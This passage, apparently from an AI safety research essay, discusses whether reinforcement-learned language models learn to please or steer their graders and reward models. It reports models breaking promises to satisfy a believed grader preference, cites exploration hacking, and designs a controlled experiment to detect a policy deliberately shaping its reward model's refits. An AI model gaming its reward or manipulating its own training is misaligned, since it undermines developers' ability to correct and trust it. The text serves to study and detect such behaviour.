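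A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Over training, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences in coding style over those of users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers.

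This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader prefers, at least on these coding tasks and without safety training. But the grader's supposed preferences were fixed regardless of what the models did. Pleasing a grader also brings an immediate reward, whereas steering a reward model may mean accepting lower scores until the next refit. To steer one, a policy would have to predict how developers will choose queries and what the reward model will learn from them, and then give up some immediate reward for later reward.

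In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) show that language models built to influence the outcome of their training can do so by changing what they explore.

### What a direct test would need

The researchers would need to know the true reward. Christiano and colleagues explain that if a known reward function generates the raters' preferences, researchers can score the trained policy on that function. The simulated preferences should still resemble people's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) bases its simulated preferences on regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. It cites evidence that people's choices between clips depend more on regret than on the total reward in each clip.

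The policy must also have something to gain, so researchers could use the earlier three-response example and make A easier to produce than B. The policy could then gain by producing C often enough that the next reward model scores A above B. Ordinary training makes C rarer, so an increase in C shortly before the reward model is refitted would be hard to explain as an unintended feedback loop.

The test would then separate what the policy believes from what it can influence. Researchers could train some copies of the policy on documents that accurately describe the selection rule and say the queries will come from the copy's own responses. Other copies would be trained on documents saying that the queries come from elsewhere. As in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the documents should describe only the process, not how a model might respond to it, because the copies might otherwise imitate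 what they read.

Half the copies in each group would supply their own queries. The other half would be controls. Their reward models would learn from the same number of comparisons, but an unrelated policy would write the responses being compared. A control's own responses therefore could not affect its reward model, whatever the control believes.

If C becomes more common only among copies that believe they supply the queries, that belief is probably the cause. If those copies' reward models also favour A more than the controls' do, the change in behaviour has affected the learned reward. If C becomes rarer in every group but A and B still change places, the unintended loop is enough to explain the result.

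A negative result would mean little unless the researchers first showed that steering was possible. To show this, they could train a separate agent on its total reward across several refits and check that it learns to write more C. They should also run the whole test under both random selection and ensemble disagreement. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, planted images made up about ten times as large a share of the labelled data under an uncertainty rule as under random selection. A policy that could predict where its reward models disagree might gain a similar advantage.
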